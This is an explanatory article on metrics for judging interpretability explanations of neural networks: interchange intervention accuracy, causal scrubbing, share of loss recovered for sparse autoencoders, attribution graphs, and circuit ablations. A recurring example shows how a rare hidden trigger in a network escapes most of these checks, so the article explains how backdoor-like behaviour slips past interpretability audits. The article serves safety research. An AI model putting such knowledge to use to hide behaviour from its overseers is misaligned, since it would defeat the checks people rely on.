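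The maps carried over to new situations, which is more persuasive than their scores. A rotation fitted to prices between $5.49 and $8.49 scored 0.94 there and 0.95 on prices between $2.51 and $5.51. Scores stayed at 0.83 when the researchers put irrelevant text before the prompt, or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". They also fitted rotations to a model of the same design with random weights, which could not do the task. Some of these rotations reached 69%, slightly above the 66% that comes from always giving the most common answer, but they fell to 0% on the transfer tests.

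Alpaca is now of historical interest, but researchers still use the method. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies a version that learns only the few directions to be swapped, and reports that Meta's Llama language models use base-10 addition to reason about concepts that repeat in a cycle. Much of the other research since 2023 examines how far to trust a high score.

### Which inputs enter the swaps

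In the network with the rare trigger, the output is *c* OR *t*, where *c* = *a* AND *b* and *t* is the trigger. The explanation outputs *c* alone. Swapping *c* gives the network the source's *c* but leaves the base's trigger in place. The network and the explanation therefore give different outputs when the base has the trigger on and the source has *c* = 0, which happens with probability 0.001 × 0.75 = 0.00075. The score is 99.925%, the same as the explanation's accuracy on ordinary inputs, so the swaps add no information here. No test swaps the trigger itself, because the explanation has no variable for it.

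The result changes with the choice of test pairs:

| Inputs used as base and source | Score for swapping *c* |
|---|---|
| At their natural frequency | 99.925% |
| All eight possible inputs equally often | 62.5% |
| At their natural frequency, but only where the output equals *a* AND *b* | 99.981% |

The middle row counts every pair of inputs equally, as the formula specifies. The trigger is therefore on half the time, which makes the omission easy to see. Nobody can do this for a language model because it has too many possible inputs to list, and a sample of ordinary text gives something like the top row.

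The bottom row reflects the common practice of keeping only inputs that the network gets right. *Bucketing the Good Apples* does this to separate failures of the explanation from failures of the network. The filter suits a study of how a network performs a skill, but it is bad for finding hidden behaviour, because a trigger that makes the network misbehave produces wrong answers. In the example, the filter removes three-quarters of the inputs with the trigger on.

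### Maps that match a network to an algorithm it does not run

The rotation for a single layer position in Alpaca contains 16.8 million adjustable numbers. A high score could come from the network's structure or from the freedom to choose these numbers. That freedom becomes a serious possible explanation when the maps are more flexible.

The theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* makes this precise. It assumes that

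- the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text,
- every layer keeps enough information to recover the input,
- every possible output is reachable from some state of each layer,
- the network is large enough, and its steps suitably ordered, to fit the algorithm,
- the network solves the task.

Under these conditions, for any algorithm that solves the task, some reversible map gives a perfect score. Roughly, the map can recover the input from the layer's values, compute the algorithm's variable from the input, and put the result in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the reverse map can choose a state from which the network produces the required output.

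The paper tests how easily training finds such maps. It compares three kinds, which select whole units, rotate the layer, or transform it non-linearly with a reversible neural network. On the equality task, rotations scored well in early layers but much worse in the third, as in the original experiments. This difference seemed to show where the network stores the equalities, but it disappeared with the non-linear maps, which scored almost perfectly in every layer. They still scored over 80% on networks with random weights. For the explanation that stores the first object, however, all three kinds of map stayed near 50%. The paper attributes the non-linear maps' low score to their still being too small.

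A second set of experiments used Pythia, a family of language models with public copies from many stages of training. In a typical input, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the correct next word is "Juana". The algorithm stores the order of the names as one bit and uses it to choose a name. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size, including those too small to learn the task. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but this is evidently not necessary for a perfect score.

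For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. The scores of rotations rose roughly in line with the model's performance. This makes rotations look more trustworthy, and the paper expresses the same intuition but acknowledges that it lacks a formal justification. Even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task.

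### Restricting the map and testing it elsewhere

One response is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. Geiger and colleagues, in their paper on computational explanation, are willing to accept that with unrestricted maps a network implements every algorithm in a minimal sense, since the map lets someone control the network as the algorithm predicts. But they argue that not every such match is explanatory. People want explanations that predict what a system will do in new cases. If a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. A map that has little to do with how the system works gives no reason to expect that.

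This suggests testing the map on new kinds of input, and results so far support this. When *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* fitted the map on one set of names and tested it on another, the score for the mango task collapsed. The rotations fitted to a random version of Alpaca's design failed in the same way. Holding back some input pairs is a much weaker check, because the non-linear maps in the paper's main experiments carried over to unseen pairs of the same kind.

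Simple maps can also make a false explanation look correct. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment in which a language model is given an extra unit that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. Nothing else in the model uses this unit, so the model's behaviour doesn't change. Another direction in the same layer determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. A map can combine the unused unit and this direction into one coordinate. Swapping that coordinate between sentences about a man and a woman then changes "is" to "are", as if the model used gender to choose the number of the verb.

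They found such combinations in real models using a map that rotates the layer and then applies an arbitrary invertible linear transformation to two coordinates, which makes it only slightly more flexible than a rotation. In Pythia, the map produced the absurd rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. The result for two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 is more worrying because the explanation is plausible. Under this explanation, the model stores whether the final digits add up to ten or more, and carries a one if they do. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but the more flexible map found a strong match, and the match held on unseen test data.

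Several further checks suggest that this match is spurious:

- Removing the two coordinates from the layer lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random directions left it at about 99.1%.
- The direction that separates sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the direction that changes the answer. For a variable that the model probably does use, grammatical number, the two could line up.
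- The same carry signal could also serve to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which has nothing to do with carrying.

Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the removal test is not conclusive, because language models can compensate for missing parts. Together, though, the checks are good evidence that the model does not carry the one in this way. Sutter and colleagues also prove that, under stricter conditions, pure rotations can produce such false matches.

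Testing on new kinds of input seems the more useful of the two responses, because it exposes a map that has memorized its training examples, whatever form the map takes. It needs to be combined with checks like removal, since a false connection between two real directions might also carry over to new inputs. Readers can learn little about the network from a score without a description of the map and of these tests.

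### Explaining some inputs well

A middling score is hard to interpret even when the map is trustworthy. If 70% of swaps succeed, the explanation might be right about most inputs, or it might be wrong about how the network works and succeed for other reasons. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) therefore lets different explanations apply to different inputs.

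Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, to add three numbers between 1 and 10, and tested explanations of each layer. The model held the three numbers separately up to the fourth layer, and held only their total by the eleventh. In between, every explanation with a partial sum was partly right, and the one that added the first two numbers first fitted best. An explanation that stores only the total scored 100% in every layer, even those where the model had not yet added anything, because the swap copied enough of the layer to carry over the source's entire answer. They call this explanation trivial because it leaves the network a black box.

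A combined explanation divides the inputs among several simple explanations and assigns any it cannot explain to the trivial one. Its strength is the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial explanation. To build it, the researchers run swaps in both directions between every pair of inputs and choose a minimum accuracy. For each simple explanation, a program then collects as many inputs as it can while keeping the accuracy of swaps among them above the minimum. It keeps the largest group and repeats this with the remaining inputs.

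On a task with 64 logical expressions, no single explanation covered more than about half the inputs at 100% accuracy. One combination of explanations covered 75%, and another covered 88%. When the researchers required only 80% accuracy, both single and combined explanations covered all the inputs. Researchers should therefore report coverage alongside accuracy, since they can raise either by lowering the other.

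The division of inputs is itself fitted to the results of the swaps. If it is only a list of inputs that happened to work, it can't be used to predict whether swaps will work on a new input. *Bucketing the Good Apples* therefore trains classifiers to predict which group an unseen input belongs to. In its simplest example, GPT-2 small computes (*x* AND *y*) OR *z*, and the explanation that a certain part of the model holds the final answer scores about 0.78. In the group of inputs where swaps succeed, *x* AND *y* is almost always false, so the answer is simply *z*. The part apparently holds *z* rather than the final answer. If it held exactly *z*, about 81% of swaps would succeed, so an explanation can score near 0.8 even when it is about the wrong variable. The classifiers could predict the group of new inputs from the values of *x*, *y* and *z*, which confirmed that the division follows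 a rule.

The same method could easily miss a rare trigger. To keep the search practical, it accepts a group as well explained if 98% of the pairs in it pass. In the trigger example, only about 0.15% of pairs fail, so all inputs could end up in the well-explained group, whether the trigger is on or off. Requiring every pair to pass would separate the inputs with the trigger on from those with it off, if the sample contains an input with the trigger on.

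## Share of loss recovered

Some measures compare the network only with itself, whereas interchange intervention accuracy compares the network's output with the explanation's prediction. Researchers scramble or delete whatever the explanation treats as irrelevant and check how well the network still does its task. They report the result as a share, which is 100% if the network does as well as before and 0% if it does no better than a chosen baseline.

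"How well" usually means the loss, the number that training minimizes. For networks that output probabilities, the loss on an input is usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6, so a confident mistake produces a large loss.

### Causal scrubbing

The most thorough version comes from *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. An explanation implies that many values inside the network are interchangeable. If a part is supposed to store only whether the first number in the input is greater than 3, its value on an input that starts with 5 should work just as well on an input that starts with 8. If a part is unmapped, its value on any input should work. Causal scrubbing makes all of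 these replacements at once.

The example network reads three numbers and outputs whether the first or the second is greater than 3. Parts A, B and C feed a final part, D. According to the explanation, A stores whether the first number is greater than 3, B stores the same for the second, and D stores whether at least one of them is. It leaves C unmapped. Suppose the reference input is 5, 6, 7, for which the right answer is "yes".

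1. Start at the end. D should be interchangeable between inputs with the same answer, so draw one of these at random, say 8, 0, 4.
2. Move back to the parts that feed D. For A, draw an input that agrees with 8, 0, 4 on whether the first number is greater than 3, such as 4, 1, 9. For B, the second number has to be 3 or less, so 6, 2, 2 will do. For C, draw any input.
3. Continue back to the network's inputs. A keeps the 4 from its own input, but takes the other two numbers from yet another random input, because the explanation has A ignore them.
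4. Compute A, B and C from these mixed inputs, then D, and score the result against the right answer for the reference input.

The scrubbed loss is the network's loss after the replacements, averaged over many reference inputs. If the explanation is right, the scrubbed loss should equal the network's ordinary loss. The replacements come from real inputs because the claim being tested is that a part carries no relevant information, which is weaker than the claim that the network would work without that part.

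A part that feeds several later parts can take its value from a different input for each. Every path through the network therefore has its own copy of the input, and the cost can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation. In exchange, researchers get a single number for the whole explanation instead of a separate score for each variable. They usually express it as

share recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − original loss)

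Chan and colleagues calculate the baseline loss after shuffling the right answers among the inputs, which makes the answers unrelated to the network's outputs. This baseline equals the scrubbed loss of an explanation in which nothing in the network matters. An explanation in which everything matters permits no replacements, so it automatically recovers 100%. The share can exceed 100% or fall below zero, and the appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* calls it "not very meaningful as a fraction" and useful mainly for comparing explanations.

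### A score of 72% that loses to a constant guess

Chan and colleagues tried the method on a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. It reads up to 40 parentheses and decides whether they balance. A sequence balances if it has as many opening as closing parentheses and if, reading from the right, the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones. The team believed that three of the network's attention heads, which move information between positions in the sequence, pass the results of these two tests to the output.

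| What the explanation specifies | Loss | Share recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (the original network) | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Two heads report the equal-count test, one head reports the other test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The same, except that the two heads also check that the first parenthesis opens | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Also how the three heads get their information | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
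| Nothing (shuffled answers) | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

A program that ignores its input would score higher than the 72% in the fourth row. Only 26% of the test sequences balance, and a program that always gives "balanced" a probability of 26% has a loss of 0.573, less than half that of the scrubbed network. On the table's scale, this constant guess would recover 87%. If it were the baseline instead of the shuffled answers, the full explanation would score about −113%. The 72% is therefore not a measure of how much of the network the team understood.

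The authors pointed out this comparison in a comment and said they should have included it from the start. They still thought the result was meaningful. The network is almost always very confident, and scrubbing preserves its confidence, so each mistake adds a lot to the loss. They expected that just rescaling the scrubbed network's outputs would bring its loss well below that of the constant guess. The accuracy column supports their view, since always answering "unbalanced" would be right only 74% of the time. The explanation does capture something about the network, but the 72% figure doesn't measure how much, because it depends so heavily on a baseline that is confidently wrong.

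The explanation in the second row of the table describes the two heads slightly wrongly, but its score of 88% doesn't look bad. Only the comparison with the next row exposed the error. Many properties of a sequence correlate with being balanced, so a test that is nearly right recovers most of the loss.

The team also studied induction in a two-layer language model, where the model continues a repeated phrase the way it went before. The simplest explanation of how the model does this recovered 35% of the loss, and one that allowed information to flow along more paths recovered 86%. One of the authors later regretted having been so confident about how to interpret such figures, and wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but a lower score could come from an explanation good enough for safety work or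 from one too incomplete to be useful. The author proposed using the score to search for explanations, but judging them by whether they help with a task, such as constructing inputs on which the model fails.

Researchers still use causal scrubbing as a standard of rigour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, calls causal scrubbing and interchange interventions popular ways to test whether a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections, causes a behaviour. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained models with most weights at zero to make their circuits simple. Even these circuits were not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. Meeting just one of causal scrubbing's two conditions proved much harder than passing a test that sets the parts outside the circuit to their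 average values, so the researchers used the easier test.

### How errors cancel in an average

A scrubbed network can do worse than the original on some inputs and better on others. If the changes balance, the average loss stays the same and a false explanation recovers 100% of the loss. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* demonstrates this with small programs whose workings are known in advance.

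In one of them, the input is a list of digits followed by a final element that is either −1 or 1. The task is to add everything up. The program does so but then adds 2 by mistake, which makes its average error 2. According to a false explanation, it ignores the final element. Scrubbing therefore replaces that element with one from a random input:

| Final element | Replacement | Probability | Error before | Error after |
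|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 25% | 2 | 0 |
| Same as replacement | Unchanged | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 25% | 2 | 4 |

The average error is still 2, so the false explanation recovers 100% of the loss. The cancellation depends on the choice of loss. With squared errors, the average would rise from 4 to 6 and expose the problem.

It also depends on the program being imperfect. The same researchers tested a program that added four digits correctly, trying explanations with the additions in every possible order. The scrubbed loss was zero for the right order and grew as the order became more wrong. A program with no errors can't do better on any input, so no improvement can offset the damage. Language models always have some error, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty.

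Chan and colleagues show in an appendix that a false explanation can even improve a network's performance. Their example is a game in which a model has to guess a bit that it cannot work out. In easy rounds, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the model guesses. In hard rounds, a right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 20, so the model says "I don't know" and scores 0. With equally many rounds of each kind, it averages 0.25 points. The false explanation is that the model knows the answer in hard rounds. Scrubbing a hard round under this explanation means drawing another input with the same supposed output. Half the time, that input comes from an easy round in which the model happened to guess the bit that is correct in the hard round, which earns 10 points. The average rises to about 2.6 points because choosing inputs according to the false explanation gives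 the network the right answers.

One version of the explanation of the parenthesis checker recovered 77% of the loss. The researchers then made the explanation more specific by drawing several components of one head's input from different sequences instead of the same one. Adding claims should lower the share recovered or leave it unchanged, but it rose to 84%. Mixing the components had diluted stray signals that a sequence was unbalanced, and the researchers concluded that the improvement was not legitimate.

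### Three ways to stop the cancellation

Readers and authors discussed several remedies. One is to measure how much scrubbing changes the loss on each input, ignoring the sign, and average those amounts. In the addition example, the loss changes by 2 on half the inputs, so this average is 1 instead of 0. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* recommends looking at individual inputs and reports that researchers at Redwood had begun to do so.

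Another option is to ignore the right answers and measure how far the scrubbed output is from the original output. A reader of the appendix showed why this matters with the example of a network that computes the sine of its input and is tested on data where the right answer is always 0. A scrubbed network that computes the cosine, a very different function, has the same average squared error over a full cycle. One of the authors replied that matching outputs is not enough either. If a network computes sin(*x*) + sin(*x*) − sin(*x*), an explanation with only the first of the three terms reproduces every output but misses two-thirds of the mechanism.

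One objection to judging an explanation by its distance from the network's original outputs is that this penalizes it for leaving out noise. When a network packs two variables into one neuron, they interfere somewhat, which shifts the outputs slightly and more or less at random. An explanation that is otherwise correct would score badly unless it accounted for every one of these shifts, which don't matter to someone who only wants to know why the network does well on average. In the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls*, a commenter answered that what looks like harmless noise on one set of inputs may be a mechanism that matters a great deal on another. This seems right for safety work, because a rare trigger contributes almost nothing to average performance, and a measure that disregards noise will usually miss it.

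The remaining proposal is to let an adversary choose among the permitted replacements. An explanation that treats a part as irrelevant should hold under any replacement of that part, including the most damaging one. If the adversary in the addition example always inserts a 1, the average error rises from 2 to 3. With shuffled answers the average error is about 6, so the share recovered falls from 100% to 75%. In the appendix, the authors report that they knew no general way to combine the original explanation with a different but equivalent graph of the network, which an adversary may want to use.

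The network with the rare trigger illustrates these points. It outputs *c* OR *t*, while its explanation outputs *c*. Suppose the right answer is *c*, so the trigger only causes mistakes, on 0.075% of inputs. Scrubbing gives each input the trigger value of another random input. This moves the mistakes to other inputs, but the error rate is still 0.075% because the trigger is on as often as before.

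| What the score compares | Result |
|---|---|
| Average loss before and after scrubbing | 100% recovered |
| Loss on each input | Changes on 0.15% of inputs |
| Scrubbed output with the original output, as a share | 99.6% recovered |
| Average loss under the worst permitted replacement | −100% recovered |

(The loss here is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.)

The error shows up in the second and third rows, but a score of 99.6% would still pass for success. These measures stop errors from cancelling out, but the score stays high because the trigger is rare. The explanation fails outright only when an adversary switches the trigger on every time, which requires at least one test input with the trigger on.

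### Sparse autoencoders

The share of loss recovered has also become a routine measure for sparse autoencoders. A language model's state at one layer is a list of thousands of numbers, most of which mean nothing individually. A sparse autoencoder converts this list into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the original list from the few nonzero ones. Each feature stands for one direction in the layer's state, and many of these directions match ideas that people recognise, such as a city or a programming language. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released a large public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The autoencoders have between about 16,000 and a million features, and their designers aimed for between 10 and 150 active at a time.

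An autoencoder provides the vocabulary for an explanation. The vocabulary is incomplete, because the reconstruction never quite equals the original state. The difference between them, the reconstruction error, is an unmapped part, since an explanation in terms of features has no variable for it. To find out how much the error matters, researchers run the model three times on the same text, as *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes:

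1. Run the model normally and record its loss.
2. Run it again, but put the reconstruction in place of the layer's state.
3. Run it once more with zeros in place of the layer's state.

Share of loss recovered uses the formula from causal scrubbing, with the reconstruction's loss as the scrubbed loss and the loss with zeros as the baseline. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows this procedure on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens (words or word fragments) each. The test deletes the unmapped part, whereas causal scrubbing would replace it with the reconstruction error from another input.

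### A baseline that makes every score high

Putting zeros at a layer through which all information passes destroys the model. The loss becomes enormous, and almost any reconstruction recovers most of the difference. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, and splicing in the reconstruction raises it to 2.2:

| Baseline loss | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| 12.0 | 98% |
| 4.0 | 90% |
| 2.5 | 60% |

The reconstruction is equally good in all three rows. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) objected to the measure for this reason in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their autoencoder with 16 million features, trained on GPT-4, recovered 98.2% of the loss against the baseline of zeros. They suggested restating the loss as the compute needed to train a language model that predicts text equally well. By this measure, GPT-4 with the reconstruction spliced in matched a model trained with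 10% of GPT-4's compute.

The two figures for the same autoencoder differ so much because a language model's loss falls slowly as compute grows, and much of the compute goes into the last small improvements. Those improvements presumably include many of the abilities for which people want a large model, so the 10% figure is more informative. However, calculating it requires a series of comparable models trained with different amounts of compute, which few people outside the large laboratories have. It is also still based on an average loss, so it does not show which abilities the reconstruction destroys.

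Most current papers still use zeros as the baseline. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead uses the average state over a batch of text, arguing that zeros push the model into states it never normally enters, which exaggerates the damage and so inflates the reconstruction's score. Scores from papers with different baselines are therefore not comparable, and readers who want to compare results need the losses themselves.

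### Scores above 100%

The share of loss recovered can exceed 100%. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports that its reconstructions recovered 103% of the loss with 64 active features, so the model predicted text better with the reconstruction than with its own state. The method uses the next token as a target when it selects layers, and the paper considers whether this could have leaked the right answer into the reconstruction. *C²R* (2026) counts any share of 100% or more as full recovery.

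That reading is wrong if the score is meant to measure faithfulness, though it is reasonable for someone who wants a model that works. A reconstruction that improves the model has changed its behavior, so a person studying the original model's errors would be looking at a system that no longer makes some of them. As with causal scrubbing, the problem is that the method compares two losses instead of two outputs.

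Many papers therefore report a second score based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original output and the altered one. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) defines it as

score = 1 − *D*(original output, output with reconstruction) / *D*(original output, output with zeros)

where *D* is the divergence. This score can't exceed 1, and it equals 1 only if the reconstruction leaves every output probability unchanged. It still has zeros in the denominator, so it inherits the flattering baseline. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports the divergence itself, along with how often the altered model and the original rank the same token first. McDougall and colleagues went further and trained some of their autoencoders to keep the divergence small, so that the features would capture what affects the model's predictions.

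Neither score measures whether the features are meaningful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which either the feature directions or the rule for when each feature is active was random instead of trained. These versions did only modestly worse on loss and divergence. A version whose directions could move slightly from their random starting points matched the ordinary autoencoders and sometimes beat them. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case of an autoencoder with unlimited features, which could reconstruct every possible state perfectly by giving each its own feature, though those features would be useless.

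### Reconstruction errors are not random noise

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that reconstruction errors are partly predictable, so they can't be ignored on the grounds that they are random. The paper studied models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. It fitted a linear formula that predicts the autoencoder's error from the layer state, using 150,000 of about 247,000 states, and checked the formula on the rest. The formula accounted for between 70% and 95% of the variation in the size of the error. For the entire error, including its direction, it accounted for between 15% and 72%, depending on the autoencoder.

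Larger autoencoders also failed mostly on the same tokens as smaller ones. The part of the error that the formula could not predict hardly shrank in the middle layers as the number of features grew, if the number of active features stayed the same. This part raised the loss in proportion to its size. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on it alone, they got worse reconstructions and features that were harder to interpret. This suggests that the unpredictable part consists less of features that a bigger autoencoder would find, and more of something that autoencoders of this kind can't express.

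It is less clear whether the reconstruction errors are unusually harmful. Gurnee found in 2024 that they raised the loss more than random changes of the same size, and called them pathological. Two later studies, which Engels and colleagues cite, made a fairer comparison by moving the layer's state along the difference between two real states. The errors seemed no more harmful than these changes. A model is probably insensitive to changes along most random directions because its states rarely vary along them. The errors seem to lie along directions the model uses.

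For safety, whether the errors are systematic matters more than the average loss. Random errors would slightly distort every computation, but systematic errors can leave the same kind of content out of every explanation, and a larger autoencoder may not recover it.

### Error terms in attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) makes the errors a visible part of the explanation. It uses transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but imitate a computing step of the model instead of reconstructing a state. Here they imitate the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block in each layer that processes every token's state separately. Replacing all the MLPs with transcoder features produces a replacement model whose steps people may be able to read.

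The replacement model only roughly matches the original. For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement's top prediction for the next token was the same as the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues made the test demanding by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The mismatch arises partly because each layer's errors feed into the next and can grow.

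To study a particular prompt, researchers build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record, for each MLP and each token, the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's. They add these differences back as fixed error terms. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, at their values on that prompt. The local model then reproduces the original's output exactly. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, the match holds only for that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it. Any measure of recovered loss would trivially give 100% here, because the researchers have put back whatever was missing.

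What the local model offers instead is an account of where each influence on the output comes from. An attribution graph draws the features, input tokens and error terms as nodes, with arrows for their effects on one another. Arrows lead out of an error node but never into it, since nobody knows what produced the error. The graph therefore shows how much of an output rests on unexplained computation. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) gives two scores from Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring such graphs, for graphs in which the user has sorted features into groups:

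- The replacement score is the fraction of the influence running from the input tokens to the output that passes through the grouped features.
- The completeness score is the fraction of the arrows into the graph's nodes that start from grouped features, with each node weighted by its influence on the output.

Each of these scores is for a single prompt, so averaging over many inputs can't hide rare failures. The scores also depend on how much of the graph the researchers keep. Ameisen and colleagues typically remove 90% of the nodes before reading a graph, which reduces the behaviour it explains by about 20%.

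Even a graph with tiny error terms could describe the wrong mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues test for this by changing a feature's strength in the original model and checking whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. The responses were mostly of the kind predicted, with some deviations. The graphs also don't explain why the original model attended to particular tokens, because the local model holds attention fixed.

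In the network with the rare trigger, an error term would behave very differently from an average. On an input with the trigger off, the explanation's output *c* is correct and the error term is 0. On an input with the trigger on and *c* equal to 0, the error term is 1, and the whole output comes from an unexplained node. Someone who drew the graph for that input would see the gap at once, but there are about 1,332 other inputs for each one like it, and someone who looked only at those would have no reason to suspect a gap.

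## What replaces the parts an explanation leaves out

In an attribution graph, error terms stand in for whatever the explanation leaves out, but they apply to only one prompt. To test an explanation on many prompts, researchers usually name a circuit that supposedly produces a behaviour and replace the output of everything else in the network with other values. Any values they choose will affect the result.

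### How researchers score a circuit

The most studied circuit belongs to GPT-2 small. Its task is the one from the mango example, where the model has to name the person who receives the object. Researchers call this indirect object identification (IOI), and in 2023 Wang and colleagues described a circuit of 26 attention heads for it. Testing such a circuit takes three steps:

1. Run the whole network on a prompt and record the logits of the two names. Logits are the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities. Subtract the wrong name's logit from the right name's.
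2. Run the prompt again, letting the circuit's heads compute normally and overwriting the output of every other head.
3. Take the same difference and compare it with the first.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the common formula for the comparison:

faithfulness score = (circuit − nothing kept) / (whole network − nothing kept)

Each term here is the logit difference averaged over prompts. The score is 1 if the circuit does as well as the network on average, and 0 if it does no better than a network with every part overwritten. It has the same form as the share of loss recovered, so errors can cancel in the same way.

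A high score means the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour. To test whether it is also necessary, researchers overwrite the circuit and leave the rest of the network unchanged. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

### Four replacements and the questions they ask

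| Ablation | What the left-out parts supply | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Can the circuit produce the behaviour from scratch? |
| Mean | Their average output over a set of prompts | Can it do the task, given what those prompts have in common? |
| Resampling | Their output on another prompt | Does the behaviour survive when the other parts carry information about a different prompt? |
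| Optimal | The constants that do the least damage | How well could the network do without any information from the other parts? |

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral output for a part. If a part's output is always close to 5, later parts rely on that 5, and a zero disrupts them even though the part carried no information about the prompt. Mean ablation and resampling preserve whatever is the same in every prompt. For example, all IOI prompts call for a name, so a circuit can pass these tests without the parts that detect that a name is needed.

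Replacing a part's output with its mean can also give a value that the part never produces. For example, a part that outputs −1 and 1 equally often has a mean of 0. Resampling uses only values that the part produces, but each one comes from a particular prompt and may push the network towards that prompt's answer.

The choice of the other prompt also matters. Researchers often pair prompts that differ in one detail. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that this made good scores much easier to get, but the circuits were unsatisfying. In one of its tasks, both prompts in a pair used the same variable name, so the test didn't cover the part of the circuit that copies the name. This was one reason the paper used mean ablation instead.

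For the network with the rare trigger, the choice of replacement makes a difference of several hundred times. The network outputs *c* OR *t*, and its explanation leaves the trigger *t* unmapped:

| What replaces the trigger | How often the output differs from the intact network's |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 × 0.001 = 0.00075 |
| Its value on another ordinary input | 0.75 × 2 × 0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.0015 |
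| A fair coin flip | 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 |

Resampling doubles the first figure because the trigger can be on in either of the two inputs. The coin flip reveals the omission, but it isn't a standard ablation and puts the trigger in a state that ordinary inputs almost never produce. Zero ablation looks harmless only because this network stores "off" as 0. If it stored "off" as 1 and "on" as 0, zero ablation would always switch the trigger on, and the outputs would differ on about 75% of inputs.

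### Optimal ablation

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two ways a replacement can harm a network. Deletion removes information that the network uses. Spoofing inserts false information, so the network computes as if it had been given a different prompt or receives contradictory signals. Only deletion is relevant to how much a part matters, so Li and Janson replace each part with a constant trained to keep the network's output as close as possible to the original.

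No replacement chosen without regard to the prompt does less damage on average than the best constant. Such a replacement is either a constant or a random draw from several values. The damage from a random draw is the average of the damage from each value, so it can't be lower than the damage from the least damaging value used as a constant.

On the IOI task, for the median part of GPT-2 small, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. Li and Janson attribute the extra damage from the other methods to spoofing. They also searched for circuits that beat the one Wang and colleagues had found by hand. With other ablations, the search found smaller circuits whose KL divergence from the intact network was 84–85% lower than that of the hand-found circuit. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a divergence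 only 29% lower. They think this favours their method, because a circuit that experts worked out carefully should be hard to beat. That argument is reasonable, though it assumes that the experts were right.

Optimal ablation suits the question it was designed for, but it is the most lenient available test of what an explanation omits. In the trigger example, the best constant is 0, which keeps the trigger off. Fitting tends to find such values whenever a left-out part matters only on rare inputs.

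### How far the scores move

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, first showed how much depends on details of the method. They listed six choices:

- how finely to divide the network into parts,
- whether to overwrite a part's whole output or only single connections,
- what value to put in,
- whether to do so at every position in the text or only at some,
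- whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one,
- whether to overwrite the circuit or everything else.

The seven earlier studies they reviewed had used seven different combinations.

Wang and colleagues reported that the IOI circuit recovers 87% of the logit difference. They described the circuit as a set of connections but overwrote whole heads, which let in connections outside the circuit. In their blog post *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, Miller and colleagues reported that the figure rose to nearly 150% when they overwrote single connections instead. Scores were lower with resampled values than with mean values, and lower when every position was overwritten. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%.

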